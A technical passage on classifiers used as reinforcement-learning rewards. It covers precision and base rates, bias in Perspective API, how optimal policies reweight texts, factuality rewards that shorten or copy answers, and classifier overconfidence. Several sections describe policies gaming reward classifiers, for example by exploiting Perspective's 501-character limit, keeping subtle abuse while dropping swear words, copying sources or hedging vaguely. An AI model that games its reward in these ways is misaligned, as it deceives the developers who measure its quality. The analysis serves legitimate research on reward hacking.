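Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s/(1 − s) = w·η/(1 − η). The weight multiplies the odds by w, which adds log w to the logit. Balancing the Kaggle set requires w = 1,400/160 = 8.75, so log w is again 2.17. In theory, then, weighting has the same effect on calibration as resampling.

The shift may not appear in a large neural network. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, note that weighting has little effect when a model can separate the classes perfectly in training, because a solution with zero loss still has zero loss after weighting. A developer who subtracts log w would then be correcting for a shift that didn't happen. Measuring the shift on held-out labelled comments is safer.

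Menon and colleagues recommend adjusting the logit to minimise the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates in the two classes, which doesn't depend on the base rate. One version trains the classifier on the original data and then subtracts log(p/(1 − p)) from each logit, which for the Kaggle set means adding 2.17. This is the base-rate correction from the previous section with a target of 50%. The other version computes the training loss on z + log(p/(1 − p)), so the network learns z as the logit for a balanced population. The developer can add the offset back to get probabilities for the original population.

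In logistic regression, the two versions give the same result. In a neural network, the version built into training may lead to a different solution and therefore a different ranking. Both versions assume the logits are otherwise right. Because neural networks are often miscalibrated, Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating the scores first or multiplying the offset by a factor chosen on held-out data.

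Undersampling discards information, which can make any form of reward worse. Training on the original class proportions avoids this loss, and if the reward is based on the probability or on a verdict, it also avoids having to correct a shift in the logits. Labelling more toxic text of the kinds the classifier misses can improve any form of reward.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Even a classifier with no intercept error flags more harmless texts than toxic ones once toxicity is rare enough. Suppose a share q of N texts is toxic. The classifier flags TPR·q·N toxic texts and FPR·(1 − q)·N harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, is

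precision = TPR·q / ( TPR·q + FPR·(1 − q) ).

A classifier that catches 76% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones gives these results for 10,000 texts:

| Base rate | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 760 | 90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 76 | 99 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 7.6 | 99.9 | 0.07 |

As the base rate q falls, the number of toxic texts flagged falls in proportion, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the texts are harmless at every base rate considered. Precision is one half when q/(1 − q) equals FPR/TPR, which here happens at a base rate of 1.3%.

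As a policy becomes less toxic, its training therefore relies increasingly on false alarms. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, the reward is the classifier's verdict, and every prompt has the same base rate. When 10% of answers are toxic, about half the groups contain at least one flagged answer. When 0.1% are toxic, only about 8% of groups do. The other 92% have identical verdicts and produce no update. In the groups that do, 93% of the flagged answers are harmless, and a lone flagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether or not it is toxic.

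A continuous score does not avoid the problem. When none of the eight answers is toxic, their scores still differ slightly, perhaps because one contains a swear word or mentions a religion. GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

The table holds the TPR and FPR fixed, although training against the classifier changes them too. It also uses one FPR for all harmless text, which is usually too simple. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts in some dialect, its precision on that dialect is 0.63 at a base rate of 10% and 0.13 at 1%.

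### False alarms in detoxified models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared a toxicity classifier's scores with human judgments before and after making a language model less toxic. They used filtering and steering, not reinforcement learning, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on web text:

- *Training-set filtering* removed documents with a high toxicity score on Perspective API and trained the model again on the rest. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents.
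- *Test-time filtering* generated up to four continuations. It returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- *PPLM* (plug and play language models) steered the model's internal state during generation away from text that a small classifier considered toxic.

Test-time filtering is the closest to reinforcement learning, because its effect resembles that of a pass/fail reward with a very small β.

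The methods worked very well by the automatic measure. Without them, Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for 44% of non-toxic prompts. The strictest training filter reduced this share to 17%, and adding the test-time filter reduced it to 1%.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. They oversampled high-scoring texts and reweighted the averages to compensate. Using the classifier did reduce human-rated toxicity, and the average human ratings followed Perspective's averages fairly closely across methods.

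But high scores became much less reliable. Of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the intervention got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives. The exact proportions are uncertain because so few texts still scored this high. With all three methods combined, Welbl and colleagues found only three in the highest score band.

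The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.17 with the test-time filter added. Adding PPLM to both filters brought it back to 0.49, and PPLM alone gave 0.59. So these methods do not always reduce agreement across the whole range of scores, although false positives among the highest scores are a consistent problem.

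Many of the false positives mentioned an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. A team member read 50 of these at random and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filter had apparently removed much of the plainly toxic text, so a larger share of what Perspective still flagged contained words it associates with toxicity.

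### Whose language the policy loses

The false alarms also affected what the model could write. Perspective scored 27.9% of sampled tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English, the paper's term for the dialect associated with white Americans. After training-set filtering, the model's prediction loss rose more on the African-American English tweets, which it had already predicted less well. Loss also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than male actors, and more on those about Hispanic Americans than European Americans.

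Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. After filtering, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the white-aligned English prompts. Human raters, who read 100 continuations per setting, gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference within the margin of error.

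A model can lose the ability to discuss a group without a large rise in its prediction loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the loss per token on a document of n tokens rises by at most −log(ε)/n. Suppose a filter lets through only one in a million texts that mention female actors. The loss on a 100-token document would rise by at most 0.14 per token, even though the model would almost never mention them. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17, more than in this example, even on the documents least likely to be toxic.

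In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in GPT-2 with four methods: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, a second steering method called GeDi, and picking the least toxic of ten samples. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Some of the increase probably came from testing on tweets when the methods were trained on comments, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference between groups.

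The gap widened as detoxification became stronger. GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was already about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English, and at a high GeDi setting the ratio reached almost 400. Crowd workers found the detoxified models' continuations less toxic than the original GPT-2's but often less fluent, and the drop in quality was larger for African-American English prompts. All the methods tended to change the subject on those prompts.

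Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mislabel it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minority groups, so words for those groups appear more often in toxic comments than in others, even when every label is right. Rebalancing the classes doesn't fix either problem. If an identity word appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones, its rate is six times as high in toxic comments whether they make up 10% of the set or 50%.

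Training the classifier differently may help. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a toxicity classifier on several related tasks to reduce its bias against identity words, then used it as the reward for training a small GPT-2 model with PPO and a KL penalty. They report lower toxicity than earlier methods, including on prompts about particular groups. Their comparison relies on automatic measures, so it is weaker evidence than the human ratings Welbl and colleagues collected.

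### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored text since 2017. It defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language model output and 29 used it to filter language model training data.

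Perspective has also served directly as a reward. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 with 1 − s as the reward, where s is Perspective's toxicity score for the whole output. A second version scored the text after each sentence and rewarded the drop in toxicity since the previous one. These drops sum to the score of an empty text minus the score of the finished one, so the two rewards rank finished texts identically, but the second penalizes each sentence that raises the score. Average maximum toxicity over four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the first reward and to 0.081 with the second.

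Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated, but Hartmann and colleagues say they are uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalises them against a set that is half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection. Both could be partly right if the scores are calibrated for that balanced set. A score of 0.75 would then mean a 25% chance of toxicity at a base rate of 10%, and a 3% chance at 1%. The lower base rate would explain some of the false positives that Welbl and colleagues found at high scores. Since Wu and colleagues used the probability rather than the logit, the wrong base rate would also have affected their policy.

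Jigsaw also retrains the model without always telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored Real Toxicity Prompts in February 2023, more than two years after its release. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in prompts labelled toxic, although its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 changed the other way. A uniform shift in the logits would have moved every prompt in the same direction, so the update must also have changed how Perspective ranks texts.

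The update affected comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs labelled toxic changed for 13 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. If a developer uses Perspective as a reward, an update could give two runs with the same settings different rewards, or change the reward partway through a long run.

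Some of Perspective's other weaknesses would be easy for a policy to exploit. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processes only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Wu and colleagues' outputs of at most 48 tokens would usually fit, but a policy writing longer answers would get no penalty for toxic text beyond the limit. Perspective also gave an insult a score of 0.97 in English but only 0.10 in Hindi.

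In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) found that Perspective labelled all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words as toxic but missed most examples of subtler abuse, such as blackmail and stereotyping. They wrote the test to expose Perspective's weaknesses and kept many examples because it got them wrong, so the results are weak evidence of its average accuracy. But a policy trained on a reward with these errors could learn to drop swear words and keep the subtler abuse.

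### Grading a policy with the classifier that trained it

Wu and colleagues used Perspective both to compute the reward and to measure the result. A lower score from the reward classifier shows that training raised the reward, but not why. The earlier classifier, with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.01, would flag 1.75% of the texts from a policy with 1% toxic output, 0.76% correctly and 0.99% by mistake. If training eliminated only the false alarms, the share of flagged texts would fall by 57%, but the policy would be just as toxic.

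A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues trained their own classifier as the reward and measured the result with Perspective. Average maximum toxicity over 25 samples fell from 0.527 to 0.206. This is better evidence than a fall in their own classifier's score would be, but Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also supplied the comments they trained on. A policy that stopped mentioning gay people might well score better on both.

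Li and colleagues knew that a policy can learn to exploit the classifier. They divided the rewards into ranges and added random noise within each range, so that the policy would learn from large differences in score rather than small ones. This should reduce the influence of tiny score differences among harmless texts, but a text that the classifier confidently mistakes for toxic would still get a low reward.

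Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity on a larger scale. Researchers used Perspective to label datasets, trained models on those labels, and then evaluated the models with Perspective. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes scores well on such a test. Human ratings avoid this problem, as they did for Welbl and colleagues, if the raters don't share the biases of the people who labelled the classifier's training data.

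### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. It gives falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat an experiment that used Perspective as a reward, because the policy would generate new texts that Perspective would have to score. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers compare other classifiers with it but can't replace it during training.

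Detoxify is the obvious open substitute for Perspective, and anyone can download it and keep it unchanged. Its training data come from three Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and probably many of the same labelling errors. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

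OpenAI's moderation service is free, but as with Perspective, the provider can change the model behind it, because users call it by a name that always points to the latest model. Its fixed list of 13 categories also may not match what a developer wants to discourage.

Developers can avoid silent updates by keeping a copy of a guard model with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. These models take a written policy as part of their input, so a developer can define toxicity for the task. But changing the policy's wording can change the verdicts, and Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

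## What kind of shift reinforcement learning produces

The precision calculations for toxicity kept the classifier's TPR and FPR fixed while the base rate fell. That is reasonable for a collection that happens to contain fewer toxic texts, but not for a policy trained on the classifier's scores. Such a policy learns to write more of whatever scores well, so both rates rise. Under the optimal policy, the share of texts at a given score that are truly positive stays fixed instead.

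### How the optimal policy reweights texts

Call a text good if its true label is c = 1 and bad if c = 0. Suppose first that the reward depends only on the true label, as it nearly does when an answer key grades arithmetic. A good text earns r₁ and a bad one r₀. The optimal policy then changes only the balance between the two classes, because all of a prompt's answers in one class get the same factor, exp(r/β)/Z(x). If q is the share of good texts under the reference policy and q′ the share under the optimal one, then

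q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) · exp((r₁ − r₀)/β).

This is exact label shift. Any classifier would keep the TPR and FPR it had on the reference policy's answers to that prompt.

Now suppose the reward is r = g(s), where s is the classifier's score and g is a function that rises with it. A good text that scores 0.9 gets a larger factor than a good text that scores 0.4, so the mix of texts within each class changes too:

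π∗(y|x, c) ∝ π₀(y|x, c)·exp(g(s)/β).

High-scoring texts become more common among the good texts, which raises the TPR, and among the bad texts, which raises the FPR.

But consider only the answers to a prompt that have one particular score. They all get the same factor, exp(g(s)/β)/Z(x), whether they are good or bad. The factor cancels when one works out what share of them is good:

P∗(c = 1 | x, s) = P₀(c = 1 | x, s).

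If 70% of the reference policy's answers with a score of 0.8 are good, then 70% of the optimal policy's answers with that score are good, so any miscalibration carries over unchanged. Label-shift methods instead assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same and that the fraction of good answers at a given score changes with the base rate.

The equality requires a reward that depends only on the score. If the developer adds a helpfulness term, the equality holds only among answers with the same score and helpfulness.

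### A worked example

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are good, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and β = 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by e² ≈ 7.39. The last column shows the limit as β approaches zero.

| | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | Limit as β → 0 |
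|---|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted | 24.0% | 59.5% | 77.4% |
| Good but rejected | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Bad but accepted | 7.0% | 17.4% | 22.6% |
| Bad and rejected | 63.0% | 21.1% | 0% |
| All good answers | 30.0% | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| All accepted answers | 31.0% | 76.9% | 100% |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The policy has improved a great deal, since the share of good answers has doubled. The average reward overstates the gain, because acceptance rose by 46 points and the share of good answers by only 31.5. The false positive rate has more than quadrupled even though the policy hasn't learned to write anything new, so a rising rate isn't in itself a sign that the policy has found a way to fool the classifier. A fall in precision on a single prompt would be better evidence.

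A developer who noticed the higher base rate might apply the correction that Saerens and colleagues derived for label shift. That would raise an accepted answer's estimated chance of being good from 0.77 to 0.93, but the true chance would still be 0.77.

The last column shows a ceiling on the share of good answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with every rejected text removed. The share of good answers then equals the classifier's precision on the reference policy's text, so no choice of β can raise it above 77.4%. If the reward were the true label, the share would be 76.0% at β = 0.5 and would approach 100% as β fell toward zero.

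A developer who wants to know how much a pass/fail reward can improve a policy should therefore measure the classifier's precision on text from the reference policy. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewards a small model's reasoning steps with HHEM-2.1, a ready-made hallucination classifier. The paper first compared the classifier with human labels on one dataset, where it had 86% precision and 83% recall (another name for the TPR). If the reward were the classifier's pass/fail verdict, only the precision figure would still apply to the optimal policy.

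GRPO reaches the ceiling much sooner than the table suggests. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that dividing by the standard deviation turns the reward gap of 1 between accepted and rejected answers into 1/√(a(1 − a)), where a is the share of the current policy's answers that are accepted. The gap is about 2.2 when a is 31% and 6 when a is 97%, so the KL penalty becomes relatively weaker as the policy improves. Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO runs each round to its own optimum, which real updates don't. With the numbers above, its first round raises acceptance from 31% to 97%, and its second raises it above 99.9%. Precision on the prompt stays at 0.77 throughout, because the verdict alone still determines each answer's factor.

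### Where the ideal result breaks down

The equality holds for each prompt separately, but developers usually measure precision across many prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% good answers under the reference policy, and half are hard, with 10%. With the same TPR, FPR and β as before, precision stays at 0.99 on the easy prompts and 0.47 on the hard ones, but pooled precision falls from 0.89 to 0.79. Before training, the classifier accepts 73% of answers to easy prompts and 17% of answers to hard ones. After training, it accepts 95% and 60%, so a larger share of the accepted answers comes from hard prompts, where precision is lower. A developer who saw only the pooled figure could easily mistake this drop for reward hacking.

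Very high scores cause a different problem, because the reference policy may produce too few texts with such scores to measure what share of them is good. Suppose one in 10,000 of its texts has a logit of 7 and the rest have a logit of 2. With the logit as reward and β = 0.5, the rare texts gain a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over the rest and become 69% of the optimal policy's output. A developer who labelled 1,000 texts from the reference policy would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the rare ones. The equality would still hold, but nobody would know what share of the rare texts is good. Those texts may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

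The derivation concerns an optimum that a real policy may be unable to represent. Dymetman argues that a restricted policy under a small β tends to concentrate on a few accepted texts, and gives an example with five possible texts, three of them acceptable. One candidate policy nearly preserves the reference policy's mix of acceptable texts, but 7% of its output is unacceptable. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single acceptable text, and only 2% of its output is unacceptable. For β below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the KL-regularised objective because the gain in acceptance outweighs the lost variety.

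Once a policy has converged on one kind of text, the classifier's precision on the reference policy's mix no longer applies. If the policy answers nearly every question by copying a sentence from its source, the relevant figure is how often copied sentences are good. Training is likely to favor a kind of text that the policy can write reliably and that the classifier nearly always accepts.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how well the relation between score and quality holds from one policy to another. Landesberg and Narayan used one policy's answers to real user prompts to fit a curve that predicts GPT-5's quality ratings from a language-model judge's scores. They then measured the curve's average error on four other policies. The average error was close to zero for a near-copy of the first policy, a "premium" policy and one with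 a different prompt, but the curve overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31 on average. None of these policies had trained on the judge's scores, and an average error near zero can hide errors in opposite directions at different scores. Still, the failure on the unhelpful policy fits the argument, since that policy was not a reweighted version of the first.

### A test on news summaries

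The entailment experiment by Roit and colleagues is one of the few that report both a reward classifier's outputs and human judgments of the same property, before and after training. The task was to summarise BBC news articles from the XSum dataset in one sentence. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article. Human raters found only 23.6% of these reference summaries fully supported by the article. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details, and Roit and colleagues used reinforcement learning to undo this.

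The reward classifier had 11 billion parameters and was trained to judge entailment on a general dataset, not on summaries. Roit and colleagues weighted its log-probability by 1 − α and the KL penalty by α, which is equivalent to a KL coefficient of β = α/(1 − α). They report two settings, but the penalty isn't the only difference between them, because the run with the stronger penalty also sampled at a lower temperature, which makes output less varied.

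| | Before training | Stronger penalty (β = 0.25) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters find fully supported | 27.3% ± 5.0 | 39.0% ± 5.5 | 56.6% ± 5.6 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words also in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Raters find salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters find concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

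If training had produced label shift, a single TPR and a single FPR would fit the figures from before and after. For the weaker penalty, that means

0.273·TPR + 0.727·FPR = 0.639
0.566·TPR + 0.434·FPR = 0.947.

The solution is an FPR of 0.35 and an impossible TPR of 1.40. For the stronger penalty, the TPR would have to be 1.83. If the error rates are fixed, rejections cannot fall by a larger proportion than bad summaries. Under the weaker penalty, bad summaries fell by 40%, from 72.7% to 43.4%, but rejections fell by 85%, from 36.1% to 5.3%. To bring the TPR down to 1, the raters would have had to find 89% of the later summaries fully supported.

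Roit and colleagues don't report an FPR, but their figures bound it. If the classifier does better than chance, its FPR before training was no higher than its overall acceptance rate, 64%. After training with the weaker penalty, it accepted 94.7 of every 100 summaries, of which 56.6 were good. It must therefore have accepted at least 38.1 of the 43.4 bad ones, an FPR of at least 88%. With the stronger penalty, the FPR was at least 72%. The FPR rose, as the derivation predicts, and rose further when the weaker penalty let the policy change more.

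Precision seems to have risen as well. At most 43% of the summaries the classifier accepted before training were good, compared with at least 54% after training with the weaker penalty. Precision stayed constant in the worked example because the reward there was the classifier's verdict. Here the reward was the log-probability, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a summary with score s by a factor proportional to s⁹. That factor is about 60 times as large for a summary that scores 0.95 as for one that scores 0.60, although the classifier accepts both. If summaries with higher scores are more often good, this raises precision among accepted summaries even when the share of good summaries at each score stays the same. The paper doesn't break the human ratings down by score, so its data can't confirm this explanation.

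The human evidence is also limited. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model, while the classifier's figures cover the whole test set. The margins of error treat the 300 ratings as independent, but ratings of the same summary are not. The true margins could be up to 1.7 times as wide, which would put the rise in precision in doubt but still leave evidence against fixed error rates.

The raters' strictness about slight deviations is a more serious concern, and all three agreed on only 60% of the summaries. A more lenient criterion, closer to the classifier's, would have raised the human figures, possibly enough to fit a constant TPR and FPR. The result holds for the raters' definition of a good summary but may not hold for others.

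The classifier failed to detect most of the remaining errors. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from the run with the weaker penalty were not fully supported. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article never mentioned this. The classifier accepted most of these summaries, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts from its training as well as the article.

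The policy mainly improved by leaving things out. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". The summaries also used more of the article's own words, but the copied passages stayed very short. Raters found the shorter summaries more salient and more concise, so the omissions did no apparent harm here. Under the same settings, a much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries that were too short, at half the length of the reference ones.

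### Why factuality rewards shorten answers

Reweighting alone can explain much of this shortening. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims is entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. If an accurate checker accepts only answers without errors, the odds that the optimal policy gives the shorter answer rather than the longer one grow by a factor of almost 5 as β approaches zero. This happens even if the checker makes no mistakes. The answers lose detail because the label doesn't measure it.

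*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind, which was 1 if another language model found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the policy dropped were false. This depended on the KL penalty, since the policy gave short, uninformative answers at β = 0.001 but not at β = 0.003.

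The same reward treats "I don't know" as a success, and after training the model gave that answer to 55% of one set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. Reweighting within each prompt explains why the model says "I don't know" more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the reference policy says "I don't know" 2% of the time on every question and answers correctly 80% of the time on an easy question and 2% on a hard one. With the wrong answers removed, it says "I don't know" 2% of the time on the easy question and 50% on the hard one.

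A model can reduce a penalty on false claims by being vague, much as it can by omitting claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concerns models that describe a network's internal activations in words. An earlier version of the training penalised false claims throughout. The descriptions then contained fewer false claims, but apparently because they had become vaguer and more hedged, not more informative.

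Some developers add a reward for detail to prevent this. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support for each. They rewarded F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. They also tried adding a term for the number of supported claims and another for whether a language-model judge preferred the answer to the starting model's. The results below are averages over six question sets, and the win rate is against the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

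| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| F/(T + 1) only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Answers didn't lose detail even without the detail term, probably because of the 1 in the denominator. An answer with one correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 50 correct claims scores 0.98. But the added claims were often irrelevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term reversed the fall in the win rate and lowered precision by less than two points. No humans checked any of these results.

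### Copying, and claims that are true but irrelevant

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a policy settling on one kind of accepted text, in this case copied sentences. Models answered questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of their sentences that MiniCheck, an off-the-shelf classifier, judged the passages to support. A copied sentence almost always passes. Before training, the sentences that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model wrote in its own words failed 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

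| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Refusals | Answers containing the expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without a KL penalty, every policy that writes only supported sentences earns the same maximum reward, as Dymetman points out for pass/fail rewards. The objective then doesn't favour the mix of copied and original sentences the model had before this training, and the policy trained without the penalty ended up giving short copied answers. The KL penalty kept copying at its initial level, as the theory would suggest, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty was less effective on two Llama models, which copied more on average even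 with it.

Pham and colleagues then redefined a good sentence as one that the policy did not copy, that adds information beyond the question, and that the passages support. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence can't benefit from a good one next to it. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the policy wrote more supported sentences of its own than before training. Human annotators checked one Llama model's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

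In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent comparison, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published factuality training methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and applied them all to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None produced a substantial gain over the untrained model. One method had the highest precision on biographies only because it had learned to give one-sentence answers with almost no claims. The training budgets were smaller than in the original papers (a tenth of the published number of steps for the VeriScore method), so longer runs might recover the gains.

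Two of the researchers also checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand, on claims from the untrained model and the five trained ones. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so false acceptances are unlikely to have held these policies back. Irrelevant claims are a more likely cause, since about two-fifths of the long answers contained claims that were true but didn't address the question, and VeriScore gives full credit for those. Wrong rejections matter too, because a reward based on these verdicts penalises a true claim whenever the search finds no support for it, and a policy could learn to avoid obscure facts along with false ones.

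## Generated text unlike the classifier's training data

The copied sentences that Pham and colleagues found and the pared-down summaries in Roit and colleagues' experiment were still recognisable as answers and summaries. A policy can also write text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, such as half a sentence, one phrase repeated ten times, or a rant in place of the factual claims the classifier was trained on. Even ordinary output may differ from the training data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) notes that toxicity classifiers are trained on human writing, so text from language models often falls outside their training distribution. The classifier still scores such text, often with high confidence.

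### Why the scores are confident

A two-class classifier has no output for "neither". Its scores for the two classes always sum to one, so evidence against one class counts as evidence for the other. Suppose the training set was half positive, and a text is so odd that its probability is 10⁻⁶⁰ among positive texts and 10⁻⁶³ among negative ones. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the score is 0.999. An ordinary text that is 1,000 times as likely among positives as among negatives gets the same score, because the score depends only on the ratio. The odd text's score is right if the text came from the classifier's training distribution, but it is weak evidence that the text is positive if it came from a language model partway through reinforcement learning.

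A classifier learns whatever features separated the classes in its corpus, and many of them are superficial. For example, a toxicity classifier's logit might start at −3 and rise by 1.5 with each swear word. Comments with one, two and three swear words would then score 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, which may fit the corpus well. But if a policy got stuck in a loop and wrote the same swear word ten times, the logit would be 12 and the score 0.99999. Real networks don't add up words this simply, but the training loss doesn't make the logit level off outside the range of the training texts.

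Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this overconfidence in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model often used for classification, to tell machine-written text from human-written text. Their corpus covered ten domains, such as news articles and Yelp reviews, and they tested on each domain after training on the other nine. Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% got a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and the classifier was right about only 69% of those. Nearly all the errors were human-written texts classified as machine-written, and 60% of the human-written texts got a near-certain "machine" score.

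The ranking held up better. Within an unseen domain, a random machine-written text still scored above a random human-written one 93% of the time on average, so the scores of human-written texts had mostly moved up together. If the scores of all the answers to a prompt move together, the error cancels when the reward is the logit, but when the reward is a probability or a verdict, the answers would get nearly the same reward. Liu and colleagues similarly advise treating a reward model's scores as rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

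But a classifier's ranking of texts can also fail in unfamiliar domains. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, the classifier caught 59% of machine-written texts in domains it hadn't trained on, compared with 80% when it had trained on all ten domains. A classifier trained only on peer reviews was nearly perfect on other peer reviews, but it ranked texts in the ten-domain corpus barely better than chance.

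### Odd form, missing context and labels that do not apply

Under covariate shift, text can be unfamiliar in form but still have a true label that a person could easily assign. For example, adding typos to an insult or repeating a false claim three times doesn't change the correct label.

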